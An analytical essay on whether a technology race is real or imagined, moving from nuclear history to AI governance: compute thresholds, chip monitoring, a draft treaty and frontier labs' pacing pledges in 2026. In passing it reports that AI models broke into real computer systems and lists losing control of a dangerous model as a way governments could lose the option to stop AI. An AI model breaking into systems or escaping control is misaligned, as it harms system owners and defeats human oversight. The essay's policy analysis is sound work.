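Suppose two rivals must each decide whether to build a dangerous weapon, and neither can see the other's choice. Both have the same preferences, and the table shows how much each rival values each outcome.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Build | 3 | 2 |

Both would most like everyone to hold back, and both most fear being the only one to do so. If a player thinks the rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average, and building is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is the better choice if

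4p > 2 + p, which means p > 2/3.

If each player is 70 per cent sure that the other will hold back, holding back is worth 2.8 and building 2.7, so both hold back. If a rumour lowers their trust to 60 per cent, holding back is worth 2.4 and building 2.6. Both now build, although their preferences haven't changed, and each takes the other's weapon as proof that the rumour was true. Even a player who knows that the rival wants peace should build if the rival seems too suspicious to hold back.

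The threshold depends on the payoffs. If holding back alone would be a disaster, worth −17 instead of 0, a player needs to be 95 per cent sure that the rival will hold back too. If inspections give enough warning to catch up with a cheat, so that holding back alone is worth 1, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. But if building alone is worth 5, more than mutual restraint, building is better whatever the rival does, so no amount of trust will help. Game theorists call this last case a prisoner's dilemma and the others assurance games. People who think a dangerous technology is inevitable often assume, without checking, that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma.

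American defence secretaries disagreed about whether the Soviet nuclear build-up depended on the American one. Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) quotes Robert McNamara's 1967 warning that a nuclear build-up by either side triggers a reaction from the other. In 1962 he had privately advised President Kennedy to work out how many strategic weapons the country needed and buy twice as many. Harold Brown, who held the office a decade after McNamara, observed that the Soviets built up when the United States did and also when it slowed down.

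### The race against a German bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, telling President Roosevelt that physicists might soon make a new and extremely powerful kind of bomb. The letter also mentioned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. *Technology and Society* treats the letter as an example of how a warning about a technology can start a race to build it.

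Fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, according to *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015). That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. Compton had seen no intelligence on the German work and assumed that the Germans knew as much as the Americans did.

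The Germans did know about as much, but that same month they decided against a crash programme. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) explains that German officials and physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and thought nobody else was likely to succeed.

The Allies learned this gradually:

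| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| End of 1943 | British intelligence concludes that the German programme is going nowhere |
| January 1944 | General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, replies that he cannot accept this as final |
| June 1944 | The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, describes the race to members of Congress in the past tense |
| November 1944 | Investigators following the Allied armies conclude that Germany has no bomb and will not have one soon |
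| May 1945 | Germany surrenders |
| July 1945 | The United States tests its first bomb |
| August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left in December 1944 because the project had lost its purpose, but nobody else did. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that many colleagues said they stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral qualms. Security officers forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. According to Arjun Makhijani, the scientists also did not know that officials had apparently ruled out Germany as the first target as early as May 1943.

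The decision to start building the bomb was reasonable. For scientists who had fled Hitler, being without a bomb when Germany had one corresponded to the −17 in the example, and they could not be anywhere near 95 per cent sure that Germany would hold back. But once that danger had gone, continuing needed a new justification. Groves avoided the issue by demanding proof that there was no German bomb, which no intelligence service could supply before Germany surrendered. By Rotblat's account, Groves had already said at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

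The Manhattan Project then helped to create the race its scientists had feared, but with the Soviet Union instead of Germany. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. The Soviet Union began a small programme, helped by spies at Los Alamos, and Stalin made it an urgent priority after Hiroshima.

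### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. American analysts soon predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of these missiles within a few years. The United States had far fewer, and politicians called the difference the "missile gap". The table compares the American estimates with the actual Soviet force in 1961, which was four launchers at one site.

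| Date of estimate | Soviet missiles or launchers expected by about mid-1961 | Multiple of the true number |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 | 125 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 | 35 to 50 |
| September 1961, Air Force's dissent | About 50 | About 12 |
| September 1961, main estimate | 10 to 25 | 2.5 to 6 |

The United States had about 40 of these missiles ready in 1961, so the gap was ten to one in its favour.

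The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) explains the mistake. Analysts knew a lot about Soviet missile tests but almost nothing about how many missiles the factories were making. They would have preferred to give no numbers, but military planners needed some. So the analysts worked out what the Soviet Union could build and how much it would gain from a large force, and assumed it would build one. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this assumption by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. In fact, the Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first missiles, which were too cumbersome, and wait for a better design.

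Some analysts came close to the truth much earlier. According to a declassified Defense Department history, a working group reported in April 1960 that the Soviet Union had only one operational missile site, its test range. But the official forecast hardly changed before that year's presidential election, in which Kennedy made the missile gap an issue. Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the popular story that officials withheld the true position from Kennedy until he took office.

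The Air Force, which would operate the American land-based missiles, often gave the highest estimates, and the Army, which competed with it for money, often gave lower ones. In a WGBH interview, *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara later said that the Air Force had misread the evidence without meaning to mislead anyone. That is plausible, since people can sincerely believe claims that help their budgets.

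The United States kept building missiles after learning that its analysts had been wrong about a Soviet rush to build intercontinental ones. By 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles underground and 656 launchers on submarines (McNamara, *Mutual Deterrence*, 1967). The Soviet Union overtook it in land-based intercontinental missiles around 1970. American fear of a Soviet lead may have helped bring one about, though the two countries were real rivals and the Soviet Union might have built nearly as many missiles anyway. The September 1961 estimate, reproduced in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), still held that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred long-range launchers as soon as practicable. It also counted 250 to 300 Soviet launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe, and new intelligence supported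 that figure.

### Joy's call for relinquishment

In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in the Wired magazine article *Why the future doesn't need us* that people should give up some technologies altogether (Joy, 2000). He was worried about genetic engineering, robots and nanotechnology, which builds machines out of individual molecules. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but Joy feared that a small group could misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone, and that their products might copy themselves. He thought defences would come too late or be just as dangerous, so the only realistic choice was "relinquishment", meaning limits on both the development of the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

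Joy took the Manhattan Project as a warning about momentum. After Germany's defeat, some physicists suggested stopping. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, replied that the United Nations, then about to be founded, should know about atomic weapons from the start. Joy found this reason strange and suspected that the project went on mainly because the first test was close.

Parts of Joy's essay have held up better than others. Joy thought self-copying molecular machines were quite likely within 20 years, but they have not appeared. The essay's "shining example" of relinquishment was President Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons, but the Soviet Union responded with a larger secret programme. Joy did foresee that inspection would be much harder than it had been for nuclear weapons, because companies would want to keep commercial uses of the same research secret. Maas, writing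 for Verfassungsblog, considers Joy's account of the risks partly outdated but thinks the question about giving up technologies is still important and neglected.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, answered that these developments were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. The Mechanize essay also claims inevitability. Critics suspect that such claims are an excuse that lets builders keep their salaries without guilt, on the reasoning that nobody does harm by building a technology that would arrive anyway.

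Saying that a weapon is "almost inevitable" is a weaker excuse for building it than it sounds. Suppose a weapon would kill a million people, and there is a 95 per cent chance that others will build it if one team refuses. If the team builds it, the chance that the weapon will exist rises from 95 to 100 per cent, which adds 50,000 expected deaths. The weapon may also arrive years earlier.

Even if a technology were certain to be built, that might not excuse the people who build it. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who objects to chemical and biological weapons and can get a job developing them. If George refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and do it faster. Someone who cares only about consequences would tell George to accept. Williams thought George could rightly refuse, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves.

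### When the rival is real

An engineer who profits from believing that a technology is inevitable has a motive for bias, but the belief may still be correct. The motive is not evidence about what rivals are doing.

The hydrogen bomb is the best example of a case in which a rival, the Soviet Union, would probably not have stopped. In October 1949 a committee of scientists led by Oppenheimer advised the United States not to develop the bomb, and some members hoped that American restraint would set an example. President Truman ordered the work to proceed three months later. Soviet physicists had been working on a hydrogen bomb since 1948. One of them, Andrei Sakharov, wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of stupidity and would have continued regardless. The United States tested a full-scale hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union did so in 1955.

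Writers who warn against false races choose examples that turned out to be false. The Bulletin's article uses the German bomb and the missile gap, where Americans overestimated a rival. But American analysts also underestimated the Soviet Union, which built its first atomic bomb years before they expected. These cases are too few to show which error is more common.

AI companies have real rivals, since they sell competing models to the same customers. In early 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futures Garden's *The AI Race*. The case for seeking an agreement depends on whether competitors would slow down if they could be sure that everyone else was doing the same, which is much harder to know than how fast they are moving.

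### Fatalism and overconfidence in one decision

The same people can believe, without contradiction, that nobody can stop a technology from being built and that they can operate it safely. They are pessimistic about one kind of control and optimistic about another, and both beliefs favour building.

The two-player example shows how they combine. Suppose each weapon carries a risk of accident that lowers its builder's payoff by one point, so that building is really worth 2 if the rival holds back and 1 if the rival builds. The threshold of trust then falls from 67 to 33 per cent. The rival's weapon might also have an accident, but one's own restraint would not make that weapon any safer, so this risk does not affect the choice. Overconfident builders ignore the risk from their own weapon and still use 67 per cent. Suppose also that the rival's true chance of holding back is 70 per cent, while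 fatalists put it at 50.

| Builder's beliefs | Trust in the rival | Trust needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate about both | 70% | 33% | Hold back |
| Overconfident only | 70% | 67% | Hold back |
| Fatalistic only | 50% | 33% | Hold back |
| Overconfident and fatalistic | 50% | 67% | Build |

With these numbers, the two mistakes change the decision only together, so a critic who corrected either one would stop the project.

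Nuclear weapons scientists sometimes had good reason to be confident and sometimes did not, because their estimates were only as reliable as the physics behind them. Before the first test, they worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Joy reports that a revised calculation put the chance at three in a million, and that Edward Teller, who had raised the possibility, later dismissed it entirely. The atmosphere did not ignite. But in March 1954, the laboratory that had built the first bomb tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that it expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because the designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

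AI developers only partly fit the pattern. Several of their senior scientists say openly that nobody yet knows how to control much stronger systems. People who say this and keep building rely mostly on the fatalistic half of the argument, so evidence about their rivals should matter most to them.

### Telling a real race from an imagined one

The evidence can be sorted by what it shows about the rival.

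| Evidence about the rival | German bomb | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | German physicists understood the principle as well as the Americans | A successful test in August 1957 |
| Large-scale effort | The British had found none by the end of 1943 | American intelligence had found very little by 1961 |
| Decision to sprint | Rejected in June 1942 | Rejected in about 1958 |
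| Response to restraint | Nobody tried it | Nobody tried it |

In both cases the alarm rested on the rival's ability, which was real. Ability makes a race possible, but showing that one is under way takes evidence of effort, such as factories, purchases of materials or scientists who suddenly stop publishing. Even silence from scientists is ambiguous, because secrecy can hide a small programme as well as a large one. With AI, abilities are also fairly easy to fake. The Bulletin cites the engineer Missy Cummings, who argues that a country might waste a fortune trying to match a rival's faked breakthrough.

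Failing to find a rival's weapons programme is strong evidence that none exists only if the search would probably have found one. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that a rival does or does not have a crash programme. If spies would detect such a programme only 10 per cent of the time, their failure to find it lowers its probability from 50 to 47 per cent. If they would detect it 90 per cent of the time, the probability falls to 9 per cent. CIA analysts in the late 1950s were in the first situation, so they were right not to conclude from a lack of evidence that there was no programme, but they were wrong to assume a large force instead of admitting that they did not know.

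By September 1961 the analysts believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where Soviet missiles were most likely to be. Partial coverage is more likely to detect a large programme than a small one. If ten sites were scattered at random, the chance that all ten were in the unwatched half would be about one in a thousand. The search found only five confirmed or possible sites, some of them unfinished. The estimate assumed eight launchers at each new site, so five sites would hold 40 launchers, far fewer than 140.

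An air force that wants missiles, or a company that wants to train a larger model, should not be the only judge of whether a rival is ahead. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's deliberations, and Rotblat's enforced silence is an example. Before a project starts, its members can also write down what would persuade them that the race was over. Rotblat had such a condition and acted on it. Groves's standard of proof was so strict that only Germany's surrender could meet it.

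The most direct way to test how a rival will respond is a limited pause that is easy to reverse. In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Within two months the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such tests. The three had been negotiating for years, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them all, so the announcement deserves only part of the credit. The signatories could detect atmospheric tests from a distance and could soon resume their own if they caught another country cheating.

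## Which conditions for control AI meets

Nobody can detect the training of an AI model from a distance, as governments could detect nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Easy detection is one of several conditions that seem to have made past technologies easier to control:

1. Only a few producers can make the technology.
2. They need inputs that outsiders can see.
3. People who give it up have a good substitute.
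4. It pays off slowly, so holding back costs little at first.
5. The harm it does is plain to see.
6. Each side can check whether the others comply.
7. A single failure does not defeat the whole effort.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | CFCs | Strong encryption | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes: enrichment takes a large industry | No: many laboratories have the skills | Yes: a few chemical companies | No: any good programmer | Yes for training, no for running |
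| Visible inputs | Mostly: uranium and big plants | No: vaccine makers use the same equipment | Mostly: factories, and traces in the air | No: ordinary computers | Partly: data centres, but not what they compute |
| Good substitutes | For some states: an ally's protection | Yes: other weapons | Yes: other coolants | No: weak keys protect little | Partly: existing models |
| Slow payoff | No: a finished bomb deters at once | Mostly: germs act slowly and unpredictably | No: sales brought in money every year | No: it protects the next message | No: new models soon earn money |
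| Visible harm | Yes: Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Partly: an outbreak can look natural | Yes: the ozone hole | No: secrecy hides any harm | Partly: break-ins, but the worst harms are forecasts |
| Workable verification | Mostly: inspectors can measure fuel | No: the treaty has no inspectors | Yes: trade records and air samples | No: copies leave few traces | Not yet: monitoring tools are prototypes |
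| Tolerance of single failures | Partly: nine states have the bomb, but none has used it since 1945 | Partly: the secret Soviet programme caused a fatal leak, not an epidemic | Yes: one cheat only slows the recovery | No: one published copy was enough | Doubtful: one stolen model could spread everywhere |

CFCs meet nearly every condition, and governments controlled them best. Strong encryption meets none, and the attempt to restrict it failed. This match can't validate the list, because the list comes from the same history. Seven conditions that each hold or fail can combine in 128 ways, so four past cases can't show which matter most. But control can partly succeed without all seven conditions, as it has with nuclear weapons.

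AI is hard to classify because it changes category once a model is trained. During training, a leading model resembles a nuclear weapon because it depends on scarce equipment in a few large buildings. After that, it is a file, so it resembles encryption.

### Chips, firms and data centres

The factories that make advanced AI chips depend on a few suppliers for fast memory and for the lithography machines that print the circuits. Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature, so a country cannot quickly build a rival supply chain. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese chips, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Competing at the frontier is also expensive. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared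 with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

But Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. That would buy about 96,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at $31,000 each. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or steps of arithmetic, every second, and training might use 40 per cent of that. All 96,000 chips together in one place could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, enough to train a leading model.

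Large data centres use as much electricity as a town and are visible in satellite images, but an outside observer cannot easily tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. In June 2026 Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic wrote that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and that their inputs have many other uses, according to 龙 in *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力*. Clark and Favaro added that whoever cheated while everyone else paused might take the lead.

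The payoff from cheating would also come quickly. 龙 reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue was on course to rise from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $50 billion by the end of June 2026. The nearest substitute for a more powerful model is an existing one, and a ban on further training could let people keep using today's systems. That might satisfy most customers, but not a company or an army that wanted to be ahead of its rivals.

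The harm from AI is only partly visible. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their models broke into real computer systems, but the disasters that worry people most have not happened. Campaigners against more powerful AI therefore have to rely largely on forecasts, which governments can dismiss more easily than physical evidence like the measured hole in the ozone layer that campaigners against CFCs could cite.

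### What falling costs do to a compute threshold

Lawmakers often identify powerful models by the computing used to train them. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, draws its line at 10²⁶ FLOP. If better methods divide the computing needed for a given ability by g every year, an ability that takes C operations today will take

C ÷ gᵗ

after t years. The table applies this to a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now, using the lowest and highest estimates that Barnett collects, 3 and 60, and a value between them. It assumes the H100 speed above and a rent of $2 per chip-hour.

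| Yearly fall in computing needed | FLOP needed after three years | Rent | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | $140 million | 495 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $5 million | 18 years |
| 13-fold | 4.6 × 10²² | $63,000 | 82 days |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | $640 | 20 hours |

In three years, a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would still catch the largest new models, but it would miss anyone who copied today's abilities with a small fraction of that computing. To catch them, the government would have to lower the threshold to the figure in the second column, which in the bottom two rows would mean monitoring small firms or even individuals.

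The uncertainty matters as much as the trend, because lawmakers don't know which rate applies. At 3-fold a year, almost no one could afford the necessary equipment, while at 60-fold a hobbyist could.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) also finds a 13-fold annual fall, but in the price of running a model well enough to reach a given benchmark score. It estimates that the lowest price of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science was 30 cents a question in January 2025 and had fallen to 0.04 cents within 18 months. At a steady 13-fold a year, a task that costs $1,000 now would cost 46 cents in three years. The price falls 75-fold a year when a score is new, but the rate slows to 4.7-fold after two years. If the rate slowed evenly over those two years and then held at 4.7-fold, the $1,000 task would cost about 61 cents after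 three years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year.

Once a dangerous model exists, the price of running it determines how many people can afford to use it and how many copies each of them can run. A lower running price does not by itself make a model cheaper to train, because prices also fall when companies compete or use better chips.

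California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP may already be too high. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports his view that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. A tenfold cut offsets about two years of progress at 3-fold a year, 11 months at 13-fold and just under seven months at 60-fold.

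In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for any international agreement that depends on monitoring computing. Vladimir Nesov replied that the effect depends on how much computing the most dangerous abilities need. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's strongest public models had taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that matching the first of them would still take about 10²⁶ with the newest methods. If so, monitoring under a treaty could still detect such models, though with a smaller margin than the treaty's designers expected.

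### Copies and inspections

Copying a one-terabyte model takes a little over two hours on an ordinary office connection of one gigabit a second. Developers also routinely make many copies during training, because they spread the model over many chips and save it at intervals. This is one reason Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

Small models soon catch up with large ones too. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several benchmarks. If a government allows a new ability because only a few companies have it, that ability might be available on home computers a year later.

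Inspectors have had some success inside AI companies that let them in. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how much of their AI research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents and how they divide their computing power. Outside evaluators embedded in a lab would check its figures. But commercial secrecy limits what they can tell anyone else. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A rival government is unlikely to accept an inspection on such terms.

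### How governments could lose the option

Barnett's August 2026 paper examines whether governments could still stop frontier AI development if they decided to. The regime it describes would ban training above a compute threshold, gather all sizeable groups of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. People could keep using existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous.

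The paper describes 15 ways to lose this option, and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued progress in methods; a new and far cheaper kind of AI; training, releasing or losing control of a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Difficult | Chips spread too widely to find; chip-making spreads; developers learn to train across scattered sites; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; power spreads among more countries |
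| Reversible | States or companies defeat the monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; nobody is willing to punish cheats |

Three of the four reversible items are political. A government that refuses inspections this year can accept them next year, but it cannot make researchers forget a better method. This supports Barnett's case for tracking chips and developing monitoring tools now, before any agreement to stop.

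The plan works only if governments can find most existing chips, including smuggled ones and those in military sites. Their monitoring tools must also distinguish training from ordinary use and withstand a hostile state, and developers must not learn to train dangerous models on many small clusters at once. If the monitoring tools failed, governments could still switch the chips off and let rivals' inspectors check that they were off, but they would also lose the use of today's AI.

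Somebody must also act before a dangerous model exists, and Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are. A sceptic can fairly object that the paper's argument for early action would justify controls at any time, whatever the evidence. This objection is weaker against less burdensome measures, such as a register of chips, than against a ban on training.

Intrusive inspection has a precedent. Under the START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into nuclear sites despite their deep distrust. But an inspector could count missiles without learning how to build a better one, whereas inspectors at an AI company might see methods worth billions of dollars.

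### The draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* turns similar ideas into a draft treaty. Barnett is one of its four authors, all of whom work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The two papers therefore do not independently support each other.

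The November 2025 draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. The limit for the ban is low enough that it would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

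The cap on chips and the limits on training fit together. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would pass 10²² in 18 days, but would need

10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years, to reach the strict limit. A cheat would have to be very patient or break the cap. But 100 permitted clusters, bought for about $50 million and working together over the internet, could get there in 18 days. So the cap protects the limit only if training across scattered sites stays inefficient or inspectors can detect it.

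Better methods would weaken both limits, so the draft also restricts research. Suppose unrestricted research would cut the computing needed 13-fold a year, and the restrictions reduced that to 2-fold. After three years, what takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ and still be illegal. Without the restrictions, it would take 4.6 × 10²², well below the strict limit. Checking that researchers obey would be harder than counting chips, because people can develop new methods without a large building. The draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers, which is easier because few people can advance the frontier. That advantage would disappear if AI systems did the research themselves.

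The treaty also needs the United States and China to lead it. The draft estimates that a pause by the United States alone would last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. The two would have to bring in nearly every other country and be prepared to disrupt a project in any country that refused. The draft concedes that the political will does not exist, that the United States would give up its lead, and that inspections might expose secrets. It argues that these drawbacks are acceptable because even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is not. Someone who puts the chance much lower could reasonably decide that the drawbacks are too great.

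### Attempts to slow down in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but left open whether to use them. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic among the signatories. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, went further that month and proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

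In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but observed that Anthropic was winning the race and objected to letting the industry regulate itself.

In November, Amodei (2026) answered part of this objection by outlining a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, let outsiders test it and give resident evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block dangerous training or releases. Companies would also have to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because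 authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Anthropic took two steps on its own. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is a long time when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

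Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's staff and AI agents keep improving their methods during the delay, and the delayed run can use whatever they discover. Suppose the new model arrives six weeks late and would have made research 6 per cent faster in that time (an invented figure). The delay then loses 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5 days of research.

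Waiting periods do more, because they hold back the research itself.

| Wait before using a new model for research | Delay until AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

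The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their agreement with Lifland is not an independent check. They explain that researchers lose little during each wait because they still have the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of figures fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85.

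Anthropic can answer that it delayed the run to improve its security and alignment, and that the length of the delay is the wrong measure of those improvements. Six weeks of work on protecting a model from theft may be valuable even if the next model is just as powerful. Outsiders could judge this better if the company said what it had fixed.

OpenAI proposed limits on capability instead of time. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Better methods lower the loss, so such a limit accounts for them, unlike a compute threshold. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures. But Kaplan warned that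 loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate, and that limiting it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that pretraining loss doesn't measure.

Any such agreement between companies may be illegal. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an unlawful agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Agreements between rivals to hold back a product are suspect under competition law, usually for good reason. Here the law discourages companies from linking their decisions, although such links make joint restraint likely. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the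 US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December, meaning that a leading company wants rules that suit it and burden its rivals. A rich company could more easily afford mandatory assessments and resident evaluators. But some of Anthropic's proposals would hurt it more than other companies. McCandlish expects the lower compute threshold to catch more of Anthropic's models than most rivals' because the company trains efficiently, and a waiting period restricts whoever has the strongest model. The plan also has a safeguard against capture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that obeying a federal law should not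 protect companies from lawsuits.

Governments have moved more slowly than the companies. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in November, in Shenzhen, and Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to the Chinese account, AI should always stay under human control. None of this limits what either country may train, and neither has accepted inspections.

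### The hardest case, or a shrinking opening

One conclusion is that AI is harder to control than any earlier technology. It yields benefits faster than nuclear power, is as easy to copy as encryption, and has more uses than any weapon. If Clark and Favaro are right about missile silos, even arms control, the most demanding precedent, was easier in one important respect. By Lifland's figures, the companies' own restraint gains days or weeks, and on this view a ban would mainly slow the people who obeyed it.

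Barnett draws the other conclusion, that governments can still use the supply chain to control AI, but that their opportunity to do so is shrinking. Training frontier AI depends on a few factories, which was never true of encryption. As long as training a dangerous model takes thousands of scarce chips, governments do not need to control every computer. If they wait until a handful of chips is enough, they will face the same problem with AI at every stage that they faced with encryption.

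These conclusions are compatible, and the disagreement is mostly about time. The first START treaty took nine years to negotiate, from 1982 to 1991. If an ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, progress in methods would bring it below 10²² FLOP, where the draft treaty stops monitoring, in about eight years at 3-fold a year, three and a half at 13-fold and just over two at 60-fold. At any of these rates, an AI treaty that took as long as START would come too late to contain today's abilities, though it might still contain more dangerous ones that needed more computing. The atmospheric test ban shows that governments can finish a treaty much faster once they are ready. Restrictions that held progress in methods to 2-fold a year would give negotiators about 13 years, but they would have to start before the treaty was finished.
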